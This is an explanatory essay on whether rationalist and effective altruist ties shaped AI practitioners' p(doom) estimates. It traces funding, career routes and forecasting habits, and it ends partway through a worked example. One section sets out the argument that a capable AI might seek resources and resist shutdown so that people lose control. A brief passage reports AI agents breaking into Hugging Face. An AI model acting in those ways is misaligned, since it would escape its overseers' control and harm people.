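# Rationalist and effective altruist influence on AI practitioners' risk estimates

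## What is being claimed about rationalists, effective altruists and AI risk estimates?

Many people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence think it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and some put a substantial probability on it. Many of them have ties to two overlapping groups, the rationalist community and the effective altruism movement, whose members were discussing the danger long before it became mainstream. Critics suspect that the high estimates come from the communities' influence rather than the evidence. Defenders reply that the communities noticed a real problem early.

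The dispute reached American politics in September 2026. After prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Academics had already made a more careful version of the charge. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", by which they mean a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together.

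### The two communities

The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote roughly 700 blog posts on how to reason well between 2006 and 2009, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong for people who had liked them. The forum's lead moderator writes in the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that one reasoning process is more rational than another if it leads to true beliefs and good decisions more often. Members state their beliefs as probabilities, like to bet on them, and applaud people who admit a mistake. The moderator also writes that Yudkowsky founded the forum partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI.

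Effective altruism (EA) began among philosophers at Oxford. In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes a search for problems that are large, neglected and open to progress. Its examples include malaria nets, factory farming and AI. Part of the reason for including AI is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, since extinction would prevent all future generations as well as ending the present one.

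AI dominates effective altruism less than the movement's critics suggest. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* asked about 1,850 people in the movement how much priority each cause should get. AI risks were a top priority for 35% of them, and global health and poverty for 30%. Highly engaged respondents were more concerned with the far future, though. They wanted 38.9% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged.

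Many people belong to both communities, but many belong to only one. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why should EA care about rationality (and vice-versa)?* wrote that rationality is about how to think clearly and effective altruism is about how to do as much good as possible. A rationalist may have no interest in charity, and an effective altruist may donate only to buy bed nets and have no opinion about AI. Critics sometimes ignore the distinction, as the blogger Venkatesh Rao does in *EA Safety* (2026) when he calls the whole rationalist community the "EA formation". That may do little harm in an argument about power, but it makes it harder to explain where beliefs come from, because the communities contributed different things. Rationalists made a habit of attaching numbers to beliefs, while effective altruists built career-advice organisations and directed philanthropic money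 toward AI safety.

### Whose estimates are in question

The disputed estimates come from practitioners, people who work on AI professionally. Some lead AI companies, some do technical or safety research inside them, and some are machine-learning researchers whom survey organisers find through their published papers. Their ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities vary considerably. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that safety research especially attracts them. Leaders' ties are less clear. *Time* magazine found deep effective altruist ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but Scribner notes that neither Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified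 as an effective altruist.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers about extinction, received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other EA backers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers therefore suggested that the movement had influenced how the questions were framed. Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The criticism of the framing could be correct even if the respondents had never heard of effective altruism.

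### Credence, prior and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A prior is a person's credence before they take a given piece of evidence into account. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Suppose Nadia is waiting for a parcel due on Friday. The courier delivered eight of her last ten orders on time, so her prior that this one will be on time is 80%. On Friday morning, the tracking page still shows the parcel in another city. Suppose this happens with one in ten parcels that arrive on time and six in ten that arrive late. Out of 100 parcels, 80 would be on time, and 8 of those would be shown in another city that morning. The other 20 would be late, and 12 of those would be shown in another city. Of these 20 parcels shown in another city, 8 arrive on time, so Nadia's credence should fall to 40%.

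Nadia's neighbour has had worse luck with the courier, so he started at 50% and drops to about 14% after seeing the same tracking page. They differ because they started with different estimates, and neither has made an error in reasoning. Over many parcels, they could find out whose starting estimate was better. If about four in ten of the parcels to which Nadia gives 40% turn up, she is well calibrated at that level.

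A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Nobody can check it against past frequencies, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count. A researcher's prior can therefore go uncorrected for a long time, which is why much of the argument is about where the prior came from.

### The argument for catastrophe

The communities' central argument is that people could lose control of a highly capable AI system. Developers train a system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, but good scores do not guarantee that it has the goal they intended, so a capable system may end up pursuing a different one. Whatever its goal, gaining resources and resisting shutdown would probably help, because money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. A system that can plan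 would therefore have reason to do both, without any malice and without valuing its own survival for its own sake. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. If the system were also far more capable than people, they might be unable to take back control. *Effective altruism in depth* compares people in that position to chimpanzees, who have little say over their own future.

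A sceptic may reject any of these steps, by doubting that trained systems have stable goals, expecting engineers to find and repair bad goals as they do other faults, or thinking that no system could get so far ahead of everyone trying to contain it. Small differences at each step compound into large differences in the final estimate. If there are three steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, someone who gives each step 80% arrives at a probability of about 51%, while someone who gives each 30% arrives at just under 3%. Tests on present models can inform these figures, but people still have to judge how far the results apply to much more capable systems, and a shared background could strongly influence that judgment.

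### Four different claims

People who say that rationalists and effective altruists are behind the high estimates may mean any of four things. They may mean that the communities influenced practitioners. They may mean that practitioners' estimates are correlated, so that knowing one person's number helps to predict a colleague's. They may mean that this correlation comes from dependence, meaning that practitioners took their views from one another or from a common source. Or they may mean that the estimates are unreliable guides to the actual risk. None of these claims implies the next, so evidence of influence doesn't by itself show that the estimates are unreliable.

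A shared influence can change how people express their estimates without making those estimates correlated. For example, four engineers might each estimate the chance that an old bridge will have to close within ten years. All four give a percentage instead of writing "poor condition" because the same professor taught them to. Their estimates could still be 2, 15, 40 and 70 percent, no closer together than those of engineers who trained elsewhere.

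Now suppose all four engineers say about 30%. Each went under the bridge alone, measured the same crack and worked out the figure by a different method. Their estimates are correlated because they measured the same crack, even though no engineer relied on another or on the professor.

Suppose instead that none of the four engineers looked at the bridge. They all say 30% because the professor once gave them that figure for bridges of this type. Their estimates depend entirely on the professor's, so together they tell the town council no more than the professor alone would have. But the estimate is still quite good, because the professor took it from the records of 400 such bridges, of which 120 closed within ten years.

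Four engineers working in complete isolation could also all be wrong, if each misread a harmless crack. Likewise, proof that AI researchers reached their estimates separately would not show that the estimates were right.

Much of the political argument skips the middle step in this chain, which is whether people's estimates depend on one another. Evidence that EA donors paid for safety research, or that effective altruists took jobs at AI companies, supports the claim of influence but doesn't by itself show dependence. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community forms and spreads its ideas, but they don't measure how dependent its members' probabilities are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets their study as a warning of "epistemic monoculture", a state in which everyone reasons from the same assumptions. That would be a form of dependence, but the paper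 treats it as a risk to guard against, and proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

### Shared priors or shared arguments

The best case for the shared-prior thesis doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest or stupid. Nobody has yet observed an AI system that could overpower humanity, so starting assumptions affect the estimates far more than they did for Nadia. Many of the people who think hardest about the question took those assumptions from the same few places: the Sequences, LessWrong, and *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that made the case for AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems acting on human values. LessWrong also filters its contributors. Moderators review every newcomer's first post, may reject one that ignores the forum's basic ideas about reasoning, and apply especially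 high standards to posts about AI. Newcomers may dispute common positions, but the moderators want them to answer the existing arguments first. On this account, people who find the overall view implausible gradually leave, while those who stay take jobs at AI companies, and journalists then report their estimates as expert opinion.

Outside disagreement may not moderate the estimates either. In Pedersen and Moss's survey, people who gave AI risks a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a related complaint that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem apart from academia, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

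The main rival explanation is that people agree because they have heard the same good arguments. Most doctors learned from textbooks and lectures that smoking causes lung cancer, and their shared training is no reason to doubt it. If the argument for catastrophe is sound, people who study it should come to hold similar views, and those who have never studied it should be less worried.

Some evidence fits this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with such concepts. So at least some experts are unworried without having considered the argument. But not knowing the safety vocabulary doesn't imply indifference, since 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The link between familiarity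 and concern also has more than one possible explanation. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and someone who knows the term "instrumental convergence" has quite possibly spent time around people who use it.

A survey by Kestin and Soares (2026) comes closer to showing that the argument changes people's estimates. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they surveyed people before and after a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. After the event, the median estimate among the 89 participants whose answers could be matched was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment.

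Supporters of the rival explanation can say that newcomers heard the case and found it convincing, while the experts had already taken it into account. But Soares wrote the book with Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. A community would also pass on its prior through just this kind of evening with a persuasive advocate. The result shows that the argument shifts the views of people who choose to come and listen, as we would expect under either explanation.

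A better test would compare people who know the arguments equally well but differ in their ties to the communities. The shared-prior thesis would be much stronger if the ties still predicted the estimates, and the rival thesis would be much stronger if careful outsiders arrived at similar numbers. Both could easily be partly right, because a person can pick up both a sound argument and too much confidence in it from a community.

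## How did the two communities' ideas, people and money reach the AI labs?

The two communities had dealings with the AI labs from the start, and in some cases before the lab existed. Much of this is easy to prove because the people involved wrote down who had paid for what, whose books they had read and even who shared a house. Proving that any of it changed someone's estimate of the risk is much harder, because we would need to know what the person believed beforehand or would have believed without the contact, and there is only occasionally evidence of either.

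### The first investors

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he wanted it to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but over the next few years he came to see superintelligence as dangerous. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, posted on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky ran about the far future of technology. Legg also answered a questionnaire about AI risk for LessWrong in June 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*.

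From 2006 the Institute held public conferences called the Singularity Summits, with backing from the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the August 2010 summit. They founded DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel was among the first to invest. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested early. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky.

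So the communities' network helped fund DeepMind. But the money doesn't explain Legg's interest in the danger, because he finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before Thiel invested. SL4 might explain it, or he might have joined SL4 because he was already interested.

Holden Karnofsky planned to attend the same summit, and he left a better record of his views at the time. On the blog of GiveWell (2010), the charity evaluator he had co-founded, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. This is some evidence that a person could accept the arguments that AI was a serious problem without supporting the organisation most closely identified with them.

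Nick Beckstead, who had been meaning to ask Karnofsky about existential risks, was the first to comment on the post. Seven years later, Beckstead investigated whether Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, should fund the Institute, by then called MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The funder's opinion of MIRI had changed, but it had thought AI was dangerous for at least seven years before the grant.

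### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had been writing about dangerous AI since the early 2000s. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the subject to readers who did not follow LessWrong. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, including DeepMind's founders, and people who studied existential risk. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research grants.

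Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog the following month, calling it the best thing he had seen on the topic. In December he, Musk and others launched OpenAI. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces OpenAI's founding to the "doomer" canon.

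Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to prevent a race to build such systems. Still, a founder's own statement that a writer influenced his decision to build AI is much better evidence of an effect than his owning the book. Altman and Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about what to do.

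OpenAI's first plans also went against what many people in the two communities thought sensible. At its launch, OpenAI stressed that AI should be spread widely rather than controlled by a few. Scott Alexander, the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, questioned this in "Should AI Be Open?" because a dangerous technology might need guarding.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy (2017) listed Alexander's post among the sources for its decision to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. The grant was eight times what MIRI received later that year. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director.

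Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, stated explicitly that it wanted to influence OpenAI. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research, more study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The funder also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups in what it called the risk-focused AI community, such as Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

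OpenAI's views on sharing AI moved closer to Open Philanthropy's before the grant, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the money changed OpenAI's mind. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Friendships between the two staffs may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI may also have reconsidered on its own.

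Influence ran in both directions. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs most worth getting close to. If Karnofsky and Amodei held similar opinions about AI in 2017, Amodei could have influenced Karnofsky as easily as the reverse, or both men could have formed their opinions in the same conversations.

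Open Philanthropy seems to have understood that access to OpenAI might not lead to influence over it. One of its questions for later review was whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking. People in effective altruism have since argued about whether the grant helped to create a dangerous company. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one contributor reviewed messages from 2016, spoke to Karnofsky, and concluded that there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The contributor thought it would more probably have raised money again sooner or received more from its other backers. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would then have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's later billion-dollar investment. Nobody in the exchange tried to work out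 how the grant affected anyone's beliefs about extinction.

Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's personal relationships with grantees as of August 2017. It also took down most of the old disclosures, which it thought had intruded on people's privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. As a result, outsiders can document the ties of 2017 more easily than those of later years.

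### Anthropic, and the limits of a board seat

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with five former colleagues. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, lists the five as Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him the richest donor in effective altruism after Moskovitz, but it collapsed that November.

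The early money therefore came disproportionately from people who already believed that AI might be catastrophic, and they presumably chose a company whose founders agreed with them. This makes Anthropic a poor test of whether funding changes beliefs. Its founders had worked on safety at OpenAI before Tallinn invested, so their worry about AI may show only that he chose to fund people who were already worried. The investors did make it possible for such people to run a leading lab, which changes whose estimates the public hears.

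The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 tested how much power the communities' ties gave them. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined it. Another director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of a large effective altruist charity. Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and Toner and McCauley were off the board.

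The board's stated complaint was about honesty, and two of the four directors who voted against Altman had no comparable ties to the communities, although commentators widely described this as an effective altruist coup. The episode shows that people from the communities had reached positions of formal authority, but that this authority gave them little power once staff and investors refused to go along with it. The employees' signatures are weak evidence about how much risk they saw. More of them might have sided with the directors if nearly all had absorbed the communities' outlook, but they also had shares to protect and colleagues to stand by.

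### Career routes

Most people at the labs never met Tallinn or Karnofsky. If the communities reached them, it was usually through a student group, an advice service or a training programme, often funded by the same donors. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes this from the funder's side. Asya, who wrote it, works on the team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that tries to bring talented people into work on catastrophic risks. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

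In 2023 the team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. They included employees of AI labs, staff of AI safety and policy organisations, and promising newcomers. Respondents were allowed to name up to four influences, without prompting. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. Yudkowsky's writing came fourth with 11%, compared with 4% for Bostrom's. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

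This is unusually direct evidence of an effect, since people were describing what had changed their own careers, but it has two large limits. First, the funder chose to ask people who were doing, or were likely to do, work it valued, so the results can't be generalized to the typical lab engineer. Second, the question was about careers, not beliefs about risk. Somebody who already feared AI and then met a future employer at a student retreat would truthfully name the retreat, even though it had not changed their view of the danger.

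Gabe, one of the people whose stories Asya tells, was given a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined a group of seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. He went to a long workshop in California and then a technical bootcamp, interned at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and ran Harvard's AI safety group. Several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI. At almost every stage he was meeting people who took the risk seriously, and he would have had few natural occasions to meet a sceptic.

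80,000 Hours works on a larger scale. It gave away nearly 123,000 books between 2022 and 2024 and holds around 1,400 advice calls a year, according to its own review of 2023 to mid-2025. In early 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It knows of 142 people who found jobs through its job board in 2024, across all the causes it covers, and thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. One undated listing on the board shows 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security.

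The organisation also tries to estimate what would have happened without it, at least for jobs. Since 2023 it has run 491 candidate searches for employers and learned of 24 placements in which its search made some difference. Even a service designed to change where people work can usually demonstrate an effect in only a small minority of cases, and effects on beliefs are harder to trace.

MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, is the most important training route into technical work. By its 2026 summer round, MATS had taken 446 fellows, and its mentors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS later reported a total above 500 and said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. That figure doesn't show how many work at the labs rather than at nonprofits, universities or governments.

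In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS contacted alumni of its first four rounds and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Among them, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods of controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni gave the same answer too late to be counted, and two of these three described jobs at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a model on an enormous body of text. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the true share still in safety work was probably lower.

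A few alumni commented on more than jobs. One said that the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which comes close to describing one person adopting another's beliefs. But this person's example was a model of how transformers (the type of neural network behind current language systems) work, which is the kind of thing a research apprenticeship is meant to teach. In the same conversations, a fellow might also pick up a mentor's sense of how likely catastrophe is, with much less chance of finding out whether it was right.

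These programmes have also changed the relationship between the communities and the labs. In 2010 the Singularity Institute was a small, unusual organisation whose conference happened to attract DeepMind's founders. Now lab researchers mentor newcomers, and people who came through the programmes hire others. Someone who enters the field in 2026 may hear the standard arguments from a colleague at Anthropic and never learn that they once circulated on a mailing list.

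### Less talk of effective altruism

As the ties have multiplied, the organisations involved have become less keen on the effective altruist name. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that the funder now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, that people confused it with other organisations, and that "open" suited it less well than when it published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert. The reasons given did not include effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Vox much the same in *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), saying that the change was not meant to solve a problem. The article's introduction still called the funder "inescapably associated" with the movement.

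Ten months later, Berger was franker, telling Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" and that the movement's reputation had been damaged many times. He still agreed with the goal of using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible, and Coefficient Giving still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. 80,000 Hours left its parent charity in April 2025, expecting to gain more legal, financial and reputational independence.

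At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. Many readers found this hard to take at face value because she was by then married to Karnofsky, who had joined the company. It may still be true, since a person can be close to a movement's founders and funders without considering herself a member. After Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud, people also had good reason not to volunteer the association. Self-description is therefore a poor measure of influence. A survey that only asked lab employees whether they were effective altruists would miss those who had read the books and attended the retreats but dropped the label.

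Money may also start to flow from the labs' staff to Coefficient Giving. Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for the philanthropy that would follow the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger denies running the "Anthropic Foundation", and points out that his organisation's interests also overlap with those of OpenAI's foundation. Coefficient Giving's grantees also work with rival labs. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger says that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy.

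Berger's history is one of the few in which we can see a change of mind. He joined more than a decade ago to research global health and was somewhat sceptical of the work on AI, but he now thinks those early bets look prescient. He had spent all those years among colleagues who were worried about AI, which fits the idea that opinions spread through a community. He attributes the change to the progress of AI over the past couple of years, which might have moved someone outside the community in the same direction. Because he was exposed to both his colleagues' views and this progress, we can't tell from his testimony alone how much each influenced him.

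### Is it an ideology spread by money?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the most sweeping critique. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements that hoped technology would transform or surpass humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven form a single bundle with roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that this bundle explains why companies are trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while its systems harm marginalised people.

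There is good evidence that a small intellectual scene helped make AGI a respectable goal, and Altman has more or less said so. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in transhumanist circles, the Singularity Institute took its name from an idea popular in those circles, and DeepMind's founders found an investor through the institute's conference.

The danger may still be real. People can arrive at a true belief through a movement with an ugly ancestry, and whether a capable system would resist being switched off depends on how such systems work. The worry also predates both communities and their funding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of catastrophe if machines came to dominate us as they grew more capable.

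The bundle is also too broad to explain risk estimates well. Torres regards effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as having nearly identical visions of the future. They may agree on how wonderful a future with superintelligence could be, but effective altruists expect a substantial chance of disaster on the way, while effective accelerationists mostly dismiss the idea. An ideology common to both cannot by itself explain why one group gives high estimates. It might explain why both think that AGI is coming and will transform everything, which is a premise of the argument for catastrophe but not enough to establish it.

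Ahmed and colleagues argue, more narrowly and more convincingly, that shared practices hold the AI safety community together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and later notices how far the community's ideas have spread into industry, universities and government. Gabe took a very similar route to OpenAI. Ahmed and colleagues also stress the money that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund spread across the field in 2022, and note that the community outlasted the fund's collapse.

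The study's evidence is about the community's practices. A defender can fairly reply that every research field has places to talk, ways to recruit students and prizes for good work. The practices would count against the members' beliefs only if the study showed that those practices filter out good objections or reward high estimates over accurate ones.

Transformer's essay on insularity reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into work on the transition to powerful AI, while government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Funders, researchers and lab staff often live and socialise together in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a neural network, on the preferences of Anthropic's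 leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, money has changed what people study, and it could also discourage a young researcher from publishing doubts about the risk. Hendrycks did not make that second claim, and he is himself among the people most worried about AI.

Transformer attributes the insularity partly to benign causes. Academics dismissed the subject as fringe for years, so people who cared about it set up their own institutions, and EA donors dominate the field because they began funding it early. Transformer lists Coefficient Giving as its main funder, but at least in this case, the money did not stop a writer from criticising the community it supports.

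Ahmed has since extended the argument to the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists pay to place fellows in major newsrooms, that some of these fellows arrive with views shaped by AI safety, and that roughly a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of influential people in AI come from that field. Readers may then mistake a minority position for the consensus. This is a serious worry about what the public hears, but it doesn't explain how the experts formed their views, and over-representation in the press doesn't make those views wrong.

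In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it and hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that it had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller companies. Sacks later used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which suggests instead that ideological donors fund the alarm about AI.

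The accusation that Anthropic's leaders exaggerate the danger for commercial advantage is hard to reconcile with the accusation that they sincerely caught their fears from effective altruism. If their public estimates are marketing, shared priors aren't needed to explain them. A company can profit from something its leaders believe, and Anthropic's reputation for caution has probably helped it to recruit staff and win customers. But Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on the dangers of AI by March 2017, four years before he had a company to promote, so salesmanship alone is unlikely to explain his concern. Sharing a house with Karnofsky and Christiano could still have influenced him.

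## Where did the habit of stating a p(doom) come from, and what does the number mean?

The term p(doom) started as shorthand on LessWrong, where a programmer named Tim Tyler probably used it first, in a 2009 comment. For more than a decade, few people outside the rationalist community and AI research knew it. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn the public about AI.

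By 2025 academics were using p(doom) in paper titles. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much a society should pay to reduce the probability to zero, but calls estimating it "a daunting task" and makes no prediction. There is no standard method for estimating it, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, so people weigh the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the quality of government differently.

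In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that he puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. Critics objected to the number as much as to the claim. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the number makes a wild claim sound scientific. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thought most people would take it for an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job. Shendruk's article also shows how easily such a figure can change when repeated. It quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes a 10% chance that AI destroys us by 2030, less than half as long.

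### Credences, bets and scores

Rationalists will give a credence for an event that can happen only once. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of someone who thinks a sports team has a 20% chance of winning. Even if the two teams have never played each other, she should regard 4 to 1 as fair odds. If she stakes $1 at those odds, she gains $4 one time in five and loses $1 the other four times, so she breaks even on average. People who have to bet at the odds they state have a good reason not to exaggerate.

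A prediction market does the same for a crowd. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 30 cents suggests that they collectively think it about 30% likely. Rationalists knew the idea from the beginning, because Yudkowsky wrote many of his early posts for Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, who had long promoted such markets.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the habit its best scientific support. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains that Tetlock noticed expert predictions were often too vague to be proved wrong. For example, a warning that some country may soon face a currency crisis has no deadline and doesn't specify what would count as a crisis. Tetlock's remedy was to ask precise questions with deadlines and wait for the outcomes. His tournaments identified superforecasters, people with unusually accurate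 records on short-range questions about world events.

Tournaments need a way to score the answers. A common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks rain is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.21 on average. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she should expect 0.30, and if she says 50% to be cautious, she will get 0.25 whatever happens.

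None of this works well for extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet or contract that pays only if everyone dies. Harford says that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" either. People who state a p(doom) don't get the feedback that makes tournament forecasters accurate, even though the number looks like a tournament forecast.

### Five numbers from one set of beliefs

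Suppose that Marta thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by 2040, and an 80% chance by 2100. If someone builds it, she thinks a catastrophe is 15% likely, and that one catastrophe in three would kill everybody. She expects any catastrophe to follow promptly, and her 15% is the same whenever the technology arrives. When someone asks for her p(doom), she can truthfully give any of these answers:

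| What Marta takes "doom" to mean | Calculation | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2040 | 40% × 15% × 1/3 | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 80% × 15% × 1/3 | 4% |
| Catastrophe by 2040 | 40% × 15% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 80% × 15% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, if someone builds transformative AI | 15% | 15% |

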